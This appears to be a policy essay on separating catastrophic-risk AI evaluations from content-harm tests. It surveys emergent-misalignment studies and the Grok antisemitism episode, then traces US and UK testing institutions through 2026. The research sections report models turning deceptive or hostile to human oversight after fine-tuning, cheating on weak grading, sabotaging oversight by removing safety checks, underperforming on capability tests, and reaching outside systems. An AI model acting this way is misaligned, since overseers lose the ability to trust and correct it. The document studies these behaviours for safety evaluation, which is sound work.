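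Loss-of-control tests have to measure both capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do). A model is likely to disable its monitoring software only if it has both the ability and the tendency to do so. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that give models access to dangerous tools, found that capability was "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Some models that rarely misused the tools under ordinary conditions did so much more often under pressure. Because tests for catastrophic risks include measures of both, the distinction between capability and propensity does not separate them from tests for harmful content.

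### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with answers that had security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment and also found it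 in a model from Alibaba.

One flaw in training produced both hateful content and hostility to human control. The hostility is weaker evidence of loss of control than it sounds, because writing that AI should rule is not the same as trying to escape human control.

Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In another control, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the model still behaved well on the standard questions. This suggested that the apparent ill will in the original examples mattered more than the code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later revised the finding in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), where a newer model trained on the educational examples did become misaligned when the test questions contained cues from its training.

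### Internal features that carry the effect

OpenAI researchers looked for the mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable themes:

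1. They measured the activity of 2.1 million features on the same questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.
4. They examined the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most influential feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because such a character would give that advice, and the model would imitate that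 character on other subjects too.

Other work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 32.4% of a model's scored replies were misaligned when it was shown bad financial advice as its own earlier answers, compared with 0.7% when the same advice was presented as documents.

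Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They identified the five attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) most closely associated with misalignment in each copy. Three heads appeared on all three lists. Restoring the original output of the five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. This test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads had much less effect.

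### Which behaviours change together

The most direct comparison of content harms with attitudes to human control comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. They calculated change as (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀), where *r*₀ is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*₁ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, because the rate has moved a quarter of the way from 20% to 100%.

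| Behaviour | Average change |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 |
| Anti-human answers, such as support for replacing human oversight | 0.232 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 |
| Harmful answers about biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 |

Discrimination and hostility to human oversight increased by almost the same amount. Models that changed a lot in one behaviour usually changed a lot in the others, and a single factor explained 77.5% of the variation. Weapons answers changed least and followed this pattern least closely. Discrimination, a contested content harm, therefore rose with an attitude relevant to loss of control, while the weapons answers, which isolation would group with loss of control, hardly changed.

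The effect may be weaker in newer models. The two most recent models in the comparison had average changes of 0.079 and 0.001, although deception still rose sharply in the first. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of the second model.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judge settings and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Training on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular artistic tastes, produced a rate of about 5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment. They first saw rapid recovery after retraining on good advice, but it largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat data into the training, and only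 one of six models showed significant emergent misalignment.

These limits concern how common and how large the effect is. The evidence for a shared cause is still strong, because researchers have produced the effect in many models and can strengthen or weaken it by intervening inside them. They have not shown that, among ordinary models, those with worse bias scores are more likely to resist human control.

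### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. If a model used the same mechanism to refuse requests for insults and requests for bomb-making instructions, a change made for one could weaken protection against the other.

Refusal seems to carry over between settings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of 0.72 between models' compliance with harmful requests in a chat test and in a test of agents that carry out tasks. But refusal is only part of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests and found three separate abilities. How strictly a model refuses had almost no relation to the ability behind a common test of truthfulness. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026)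 found that a widely used refusal test combines distinct harms in one score, so a good overall score may hide poor handling of weapons questions.

Removing refusals can have side effects. For internal evaluations, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that 7% of its answers were misaligned before they fine-tuned it. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. The researchers thought the training to answer every request had probably caused this. A team that changes how a model handles dangerous requests should therefore repeat the self-harm tests, which a two-track design would allow.

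However, refusal and the malicious character are at least partly separate. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment had no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, because the change appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. Classifiers are even easier to separate, since a developer can add a biology filter without retraining the model.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that by 8 July Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and spreading stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. xAI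 deleted posts, removed the instruction and stopped Grok's text replies that day.

xAI blamed a software update on the evening of 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In an analysis quoted by Simon Willison (2025), xAI used experiments to trace Grok's behaviour to three instructions: not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI found that these led Grok to "ignore its core values" and reinforce hate speech already in a conversation. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

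Musk gave a different account on 12 July, writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). Before xAI's analysis appeared, Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that he doubted the "politically incorrect" instruction alone could have had this effect. He raised emergent misalignment as one possible cause, though nobody has shown that it was. He also noted reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally, which fits xAI's emphasis on instructions. xAI's and Musk's accounts may both be partly right, because instructions can bring out behaviour that a model learned in training.

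Grok's praise of Hitler showed a failure of values, since a chatbot with robust values would not have offered it because a user's tone invited it. The episode also showed that xAI had poor control over its own product. Two months earlier, the company had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions for posts that denied the Holocaust. But the episode was not a loss of control in the sense that safety frameworks use. Grok did not resist correction, and Musk described it as "too compliant to user prompts".

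xAI's next model came slightly closer. On sensitive subjects, Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions without any official instruction to do so. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

### Content failures as early warnings

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether xAI's evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. A content test could have caught the problem only if xAI had run it on the complete system, using the new instructions and hostile conversations. The failure mainly raised concerns about the company, because if a faulty instruction can go live without adequate checks, so can a change that disables a weapons filter.

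Content scores are unreliable warnings about a model's own tendencies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting weak grading. These models gave no misaligned answers in the main test, even though they had become more likely to sabotage oversight, for example by removing safety checks to make a system more efficient.

A model can also behave well until a particular subject comes up. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

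Internal measurements look more promising. The toxic persona feature was more active in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models' answers showed any misalignment. But the researchers already knew what problem they were looking for, and the method requires access to a model's internal activity.

### Which tests can be separated

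The best argument for separation is that a model's capabilities, such as its ability to help a novice make a pathogen, do not depend on how it describes women or immigrants. A government laboratory could measure that ability, or the ability to find software flaws, without testing the model for bias.

If a model refuses or deliberately underperforms, however, testers will underestimate the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most risk evaluations already tend to underestimate the worst case. Training a version of the model to answer everything largely removes refusals, but that version may still deliberately underperform. Capability testers therefore need evidence about deception, but not about bias.

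The case for separation is much weaker for tests of whether a model would deceive people or resist oversight. The people who run these tests should also see results on abuse and discrimination, because a sudden increase in several kinds of bad behaviour may reveal a fault in training. They could compare a model before and after a change without deciding how much bias is acceptable. This would keep most of the technical benefit of evaluating these harms together without giving a security body authority over political speech.

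| Test | Can a body run it without content results? |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber capability | Yes, if testers can get the model's best performance |
| Ability to escape or disable oversight | Yes, on the same condition |
| Tendency to deceive or resist oversight | No, because training can change it together with abuse and discrimination |
| Trained refusals | No, because changing them can affect answers to harmless questions |
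| Separate filters for weapons requests | Mostly, but someone must check what else they block |
| Political slant and election misinformation | Probably, since little evidence links them to loss of control |

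## What survived political revision in the United States

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he inherited an executive order, a testing institute, its agreements with developers and three guides from NIST, the institute's parent agency. Some of these covered catastrophic risks and content harms together, while others came close to the narrow scope favored by people who want to separate the two. If a narrow scope protects tests from political revision, the narrower instruments should have survived the change of government better than the broader ones.

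| Instrument | What it covered | Did it mix both kinds of harm? | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order (October 2023) | Weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control, together with discrimination, jobs and privacy | Yes | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | Tests of advanced models, and guidance for developers | Slightly, through work on labelling AI-generated content | Still testing, under its third name |
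| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (August 2024) | Government access to models for testing and research | Mostly no | Renegotiated, with similar agreements for three more companies |
| AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | Voluntary advice on AI risks of all kinds, including harmful bias | Yes | Under revision, with the old text still online in August 2026 |
| Generative AI profile (July 2024) | Twelve risks, from information about weapons to harmful bias | Yes | No separate repeal, but its parent framework is under revision |
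| Misuse guidance (second draft, January 2025) | Weapons and cyberattack, plus child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who did not consent | Yes, but only with content harms that neither party defends | Apparently stalled as a draft |

The prediction holds only in part. The agreements, the narrowest of the six, did best, and Biden's order, the broadest, lasted only until the first day of Trump's second term. But the framework and its profile outlasted the order even though they thoroughly mix the two kinds of harm. The misuse guidance stalled even though the content harms it covered were uncontroversial. The six cases are also not independent, because Biden's order called for both the profile and the misuse guidance.

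### The repeal and the threat to the institute

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) set out eight principles, including safety, support for workers, privacy, and "equity and civil rights". But its definition of a dangerous model covered only severe threats to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could evade human control through deception, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

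Trump repealed the whole order. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to give the government their safety test results, a duty that had nothing to do with bias. Supporters of separating catastrophic capability evaluations from contested harms warn about this kind of loss. But the administration gave a different reason for the repeal, saying in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". A duty to report test results is a regulation whatever the tests cover, so Trump might also have repealed an order that covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

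The repeal did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, but a month later the jobs of its probationary staff were under threat. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that NIST as a whole could lose as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure, and NIST's own director had left at the start of the year.

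Axios (2025) could not establish whether the administration was targeting AI safety or simply the employees who were easiest to fire. There were signs of hostility to AI safety. The institute's staff had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But the same cuts threatened more than half the staff of the federal programme that subsidises chip factories, which suggests that the administration had not singled out AI safety.

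The institute also had a potential protector in Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the world to follow American standards. His department included NIST and the institute, so he could keep the work while changing how the government described it.

### New instructions and a new name

On 7 March 2025, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested documents from the institute and its research consortium that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". Another search term, "homogeniz!", would match "harmful bias and homogenization", one of the twelve risks in the generative AI profile. None of the terms concerned weapons or cyberattack. The request supports the isolationists' claim that contested language attracts attacks, but it does not show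 that the attack damaged the weapons tests.

That month, the institute sent new instructions to the consortium, a group of about 200 partners that helped develop tests. Wired reported that the new agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it sought, and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Removing "safety" together with "fairness" suggests that the administration did not distinguish carefully between the two. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that the question by April was how Republican priorities might shape the study of powerful AI systems at NIST, an agency that had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

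In June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still kept the tests that served national security. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and study what he called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same wording to describe the mandate under the centre's current name.

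The word "demonstrable" gives priority to dangers that testers can already show. The mandate's examples omit loss of control, which Biden's order had listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The centre was also told to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it kept a political role despite its narrower scope.

The Action Plan, which the White House published in July, restored some work related to loss of control on the premise that the armed forces cannot easily rely on AI systems whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict. The White House told the Defense Department's research agency to work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (understanding how models produce their answers), control, and resistance to attack.

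### Guidance that changed slowly or stalled

In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the risk management framework. More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST was still displaying text from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), with a notice that a revision was in progress. That text warns that AI systems can worsen inequitable outcomes and lists fairness among the qualities of trustworthy AI.

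The framework mixed contested and uncontested material, yet it remained available despite a direct instruction to change it. This may be partly because NIST wrote it under a 2020 statute, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Companies also follow the framework voluntarily, so the administration may have given up little by leaving it online. However, NIST could still remove the contested passages.

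The misuse guidance had a weaker legal position. The U.S. AI Safety Institute based it partly on Biden's order and released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The draft set seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage it, and had long appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks.

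NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The comment period for the second draft closed in March 2025, and CAISI then turned to guidance on running tests. In early 2026, it issued a draft on automated benchmarks, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* describes.

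One idea from the misuse guidance did return. The draft told developers to consider a model's marginal risk, which is close to uplift, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's document invites comments on another draft until February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

### Bias and propaganda under new definitions

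The administration continued to judge what models say. On the day it published the Action Plan, Trump signed his order against "woke AI". Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order prohibits federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, which it defines as including diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory, and "transgenderism". The order calls these "an existential threat to reliable AI".

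Trump promised that the government would use only AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Four months earlier, the institute had removed "AI fairness" from its instructions to partners. The administration still wanted fair models, but by its own definition. The order applies only to federal purchasing, so developers can still sell noncompliant models to the public, but losing a government contract is a stronger consequence than a poor score in a system card.

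CAISI also began to test political content. In the Action Plan, the White House told it to study whether Chinese models followed Chinese Communist Party "talking points and censorship". CAISI published its first major results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models.

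The institute published security tests in the same report as its test of political content. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Before 2025, critics had accused the institute of making AI woke, although Ball knew of no publication that supported the charge. Under Trump, the institute began to judge models' political answers.

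To measure Chinese propaganda, testers have to decide which claims are inaccurate or misleading, just as they would for misinformation about an American election. Few American politicians will defend it, so this test is less controversial in Washington than a test of racial bias. But Beijing would dispute the test, and a later US administration could use the same method on claims that divide Americans.

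CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's mandate lists both "malign foreign influence" and hidden security flaws as risks of using adversaries' AI systems. By classifying propaganda as a security problem, the administration could include a contested category in a mandate it had supposedly narrowed.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and gave only a small group of companies access to it. Within two months, Anthropic said, Mythos had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the discovery led the administration to speed up existing work on AI policy, under the White House chief of staff,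 Susie Wiles.

On 5 May, the government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Musk's xAI was not among the companies that signed up to help the institute in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

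The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued. In August 2024, NIST had presented them as a way to "advance the science of AI safety". By the time Axios published *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the government had renegotiated them to match the Action Plan and described the work mainly in terms of security. The government kept its access to unreleased models despite this change in language. Later that month, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name and redirected the consortium's work towards AI innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

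Trump's order of 2 June went further in one area. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) established a process with three main steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of cyber capability and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

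The order contains no tests for bias or misinformation, but it also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. One expert, Theo Bearman, wanted the process to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the automation of AI research, warning that the government could otherwise not see other risks until they materialised. CAISI continued to cover biology and chemistry under its own mandate, but the new process gave cyber capability more attention and put the NSA in charge of the main decision.

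The final order was also weaker than an earlier draft. Trump postponed the signing by about two weeks because he feared it would slow American companies in their competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected to a proposed 90-day access period and welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could comply without delaying releases. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

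### Alignment in the September accord

Loss of control returned more explicitly on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

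1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff correct any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

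The accord includes alignment, so it covers more of the catastrophic risks in Biden's order than the June order did, but it does not revive the equity provisions in Biden's order. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

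On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI's latest name is part of that change. NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, updated the next day, still listed the risk management framework and a proposal to adapt it for critical infrastructure.

The accord quickly led to another institution, a task force that Trump announced in October after his meeting with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety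 teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January.

### Why catastrophic testing survived

Separation, national security value and the shock of Mythos could each explain this record. These explanations overlap, but they predict that different instruments would survive, and at different times.

If separating catastrophic-risk tests from contested harms protected the tests, narrow instruments should have survived and mixed ones should have failed, even before Mythos showed how dangerous models could be. The agreements, which were narrow, did survive, and Biden's order, which was mixed, did not. The institute's focus on severe risks probably helped it too, since Lutnick could answer critics by renaming it and still have a useful testing body. But that focus did not prevent the threat to its staff in February 2025. Contrary to the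 prediction, the old framework stayed online despite its mixed content, and CAISI continued its security tests after adding one for propaganda.

If tests survived because of their national security value, the government would keep those that help it against attackers and foreign rivals, whether or not they involve political speech, and give security agencies more influence over them. This explains why cyber, biological and chemical tests remained while the administration dropped the language of fairness. It also explains the interest in Chinese propaganda, the military case for research on control, and the NSA's role in the June order.

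This explanation doesn't fit early 2025 well. The administration ended mandatory reporting on powerful models, even though the reports could have helped security agencies, and it nearly lost most of the institute's experts. Its dislike of regulation and its drive to cut staff seem to have mattered more at first. The security argument gained influence later, once Lutnick was in charge of the institute and officials were considering its future.

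Mythos explains why testing expanded better than it explains why testing survived. After Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, the government accelerated its plans, and the June order covered only cyber capability. If Mythos had also saved the tests, they should have declined until the announcement, but Lutnick had chosen to keep the institute ten months earlier. CAISI also reported a total of more than 40 evaluations only about a month after the announcement, which suggests that much of the testing came before it.

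National security value best explains the whole sequence, and Mythos made that value much more obvious in 2026. Separation probably made the institute easier to keep, but the evidence for this is limited because weapons tests are both narrow and useful to security agencies, so they fit either explanation. The propaganda test, which the administration added, helps distinguish the two because it covers contested political content for a security purpose. On a strong version of the separation argument, such a test should endanger the centre, but it had not done so by December 2026.

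That result is limited because the party in power chose the propaganda test and so had no reason to attack CAISI for running it. A Democratic administration might keep the test because Democrats also object to Chinese propaganda, or might change it to cover other kinds of false claims. Only a change of government would show whether adding political content had made CAISI more vulnerable.

Neither separation from contested harms nor security value explains well why the misuse guidance stalled, since it dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattack. Its connection to Biden's order and its recommendations for how developers should manage their models may have hurt it. The instruments also differ in whether they are compulsory. The compulsory reports disappeared, while the testing agreements, the framework, the June access scheme and the accord are all voluntary.

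Opposition to regulation may therefore have shaped the outcome as much as opposition to content tests did. The federal record shows that voluntary testing for catastrophic capabilities can survive a change of government, but it contains no example of a compulsory test doing so. The four senators' 2024 licensing proposal would have made such testing compulsory.

### The costs of survival

The testing programme survived, but with fewer people and less stability than its work required. Kelly left in February 2025, and most of her colleagues were under threat of dismissal. In 2026, ABC News found that the centre was tiny and had no permanent leader. O'Brien, who co-wrote the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's response to the June order, welcomed its provisions for hiring cybersecurity specialists but recommended hiring specialists in biological threats and loss of control too. He also proposed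 a reserve of experts who already had security clearance, because normal hiring would be too slow in a crisis.

Making the tests a matter of national security also made them more secret. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups accepted that some details might have to stay confidential, but they wanted to see the standards and requirements. They warned that sharing these only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and argued that Congress needed the information to write laws.

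The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a detailed cyber test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Publishing who makes a decision, what evidence they consider and how a company can challenge it would be much less dangerous. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every developer. Bearman also noted that the June process had no apparent role for independent evaluators, who could check some of the results.

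Trump's order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

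The government was already in a political dispute with Anthropic when it took this step. Since the start of the year, the Pentagon had opposed safety restrictions the company wanted in its government contracts, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to remove Anthropic from military work. The NSA and other parts of the government kept working with the company. These events do not show that the dispute influenced the export controls, but that possibility is hard to test when the rules are secret.

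The catastrophic tests continued, but removing rules on speech did not stop officials from using broad discretion over a company they disagreed with politically. This is a difficult result for supporters of isolation. A narrow law could limit officials' discretion by stating the threshold, the evidence required and a right of appeal. The voluntary agreements and executive orders that sustained testing after 2025 left much of this to officials.

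## What survived in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain, the European Union and China each handled the two kinds of harm differently from the United States. Britain narrowed the remit of its testing institute without a change of governing party. The EU kept both kinds of harm in one law but set different duties and dates for each. China covers political content and loss of control in a single framework.

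### Britain's first mandate

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its range ran from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned four kinds of evaluation in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

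1. Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, and large disinformation campaigns.
2. Societal impacts, including psychological effects, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions.
3. System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.
4. Loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators, make copies of itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

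DSIT also defined AI safety broadly to include psychological, social and economic harms at any scale, from one person to the whole world. But it gave the institute little power. The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

The summit at which Sunak launched the institute had a narrower agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* listed misuse and loss of control as the main subjects and pointed to international bodies already working on other harms. Britain had therefore separated misuse and loss of control from other harms in its diplomacy, but not in its testing.

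Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept the institute. The institute's mandate, which included both discrimination and loss of control, survived a change of governing party, but this was an easy test because Labour had not opposed the institute.

### A new name and a narrower focus

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech." It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

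In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which is close to the isolationists' argument.

The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding plan, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first subjects for evaluation. Meyer (2025) noted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. The UK government's press release for the Munich announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was inconsistent. In it, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", while his department said that the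 institute would not focus on bias.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the decision. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope. He told The Independent that it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address such harms elsewhere (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

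Kyle's letter said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy). This is formally a two-track arrangement, but neither programme, as Kyle described them, would test the most advanced models before release, which was the institute's particular strength.

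The AI Now Institute's reply did not mention bias. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear models for military use, the same concern she set out with Myers West. Restoring the bias tests would not address her objection, which concerned how the British institute would carry out the security work it had kept.

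Meyer also inferred from the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping control. But Kyle warned in his letter that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute's later work supports what he wrote.

### What the institute did next

The institute grew after its early months. AISI reported two dozen researchers in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It later put its technical staff at more than 100 and its funding at £66 million a year, several times the American centre's budget in 2025. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million.

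| | First mandate | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of, and a conditional promise of yearly funding for the rest of the decade | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Weapons and cyberattack | Planned tests | Regular tests, with published trends |
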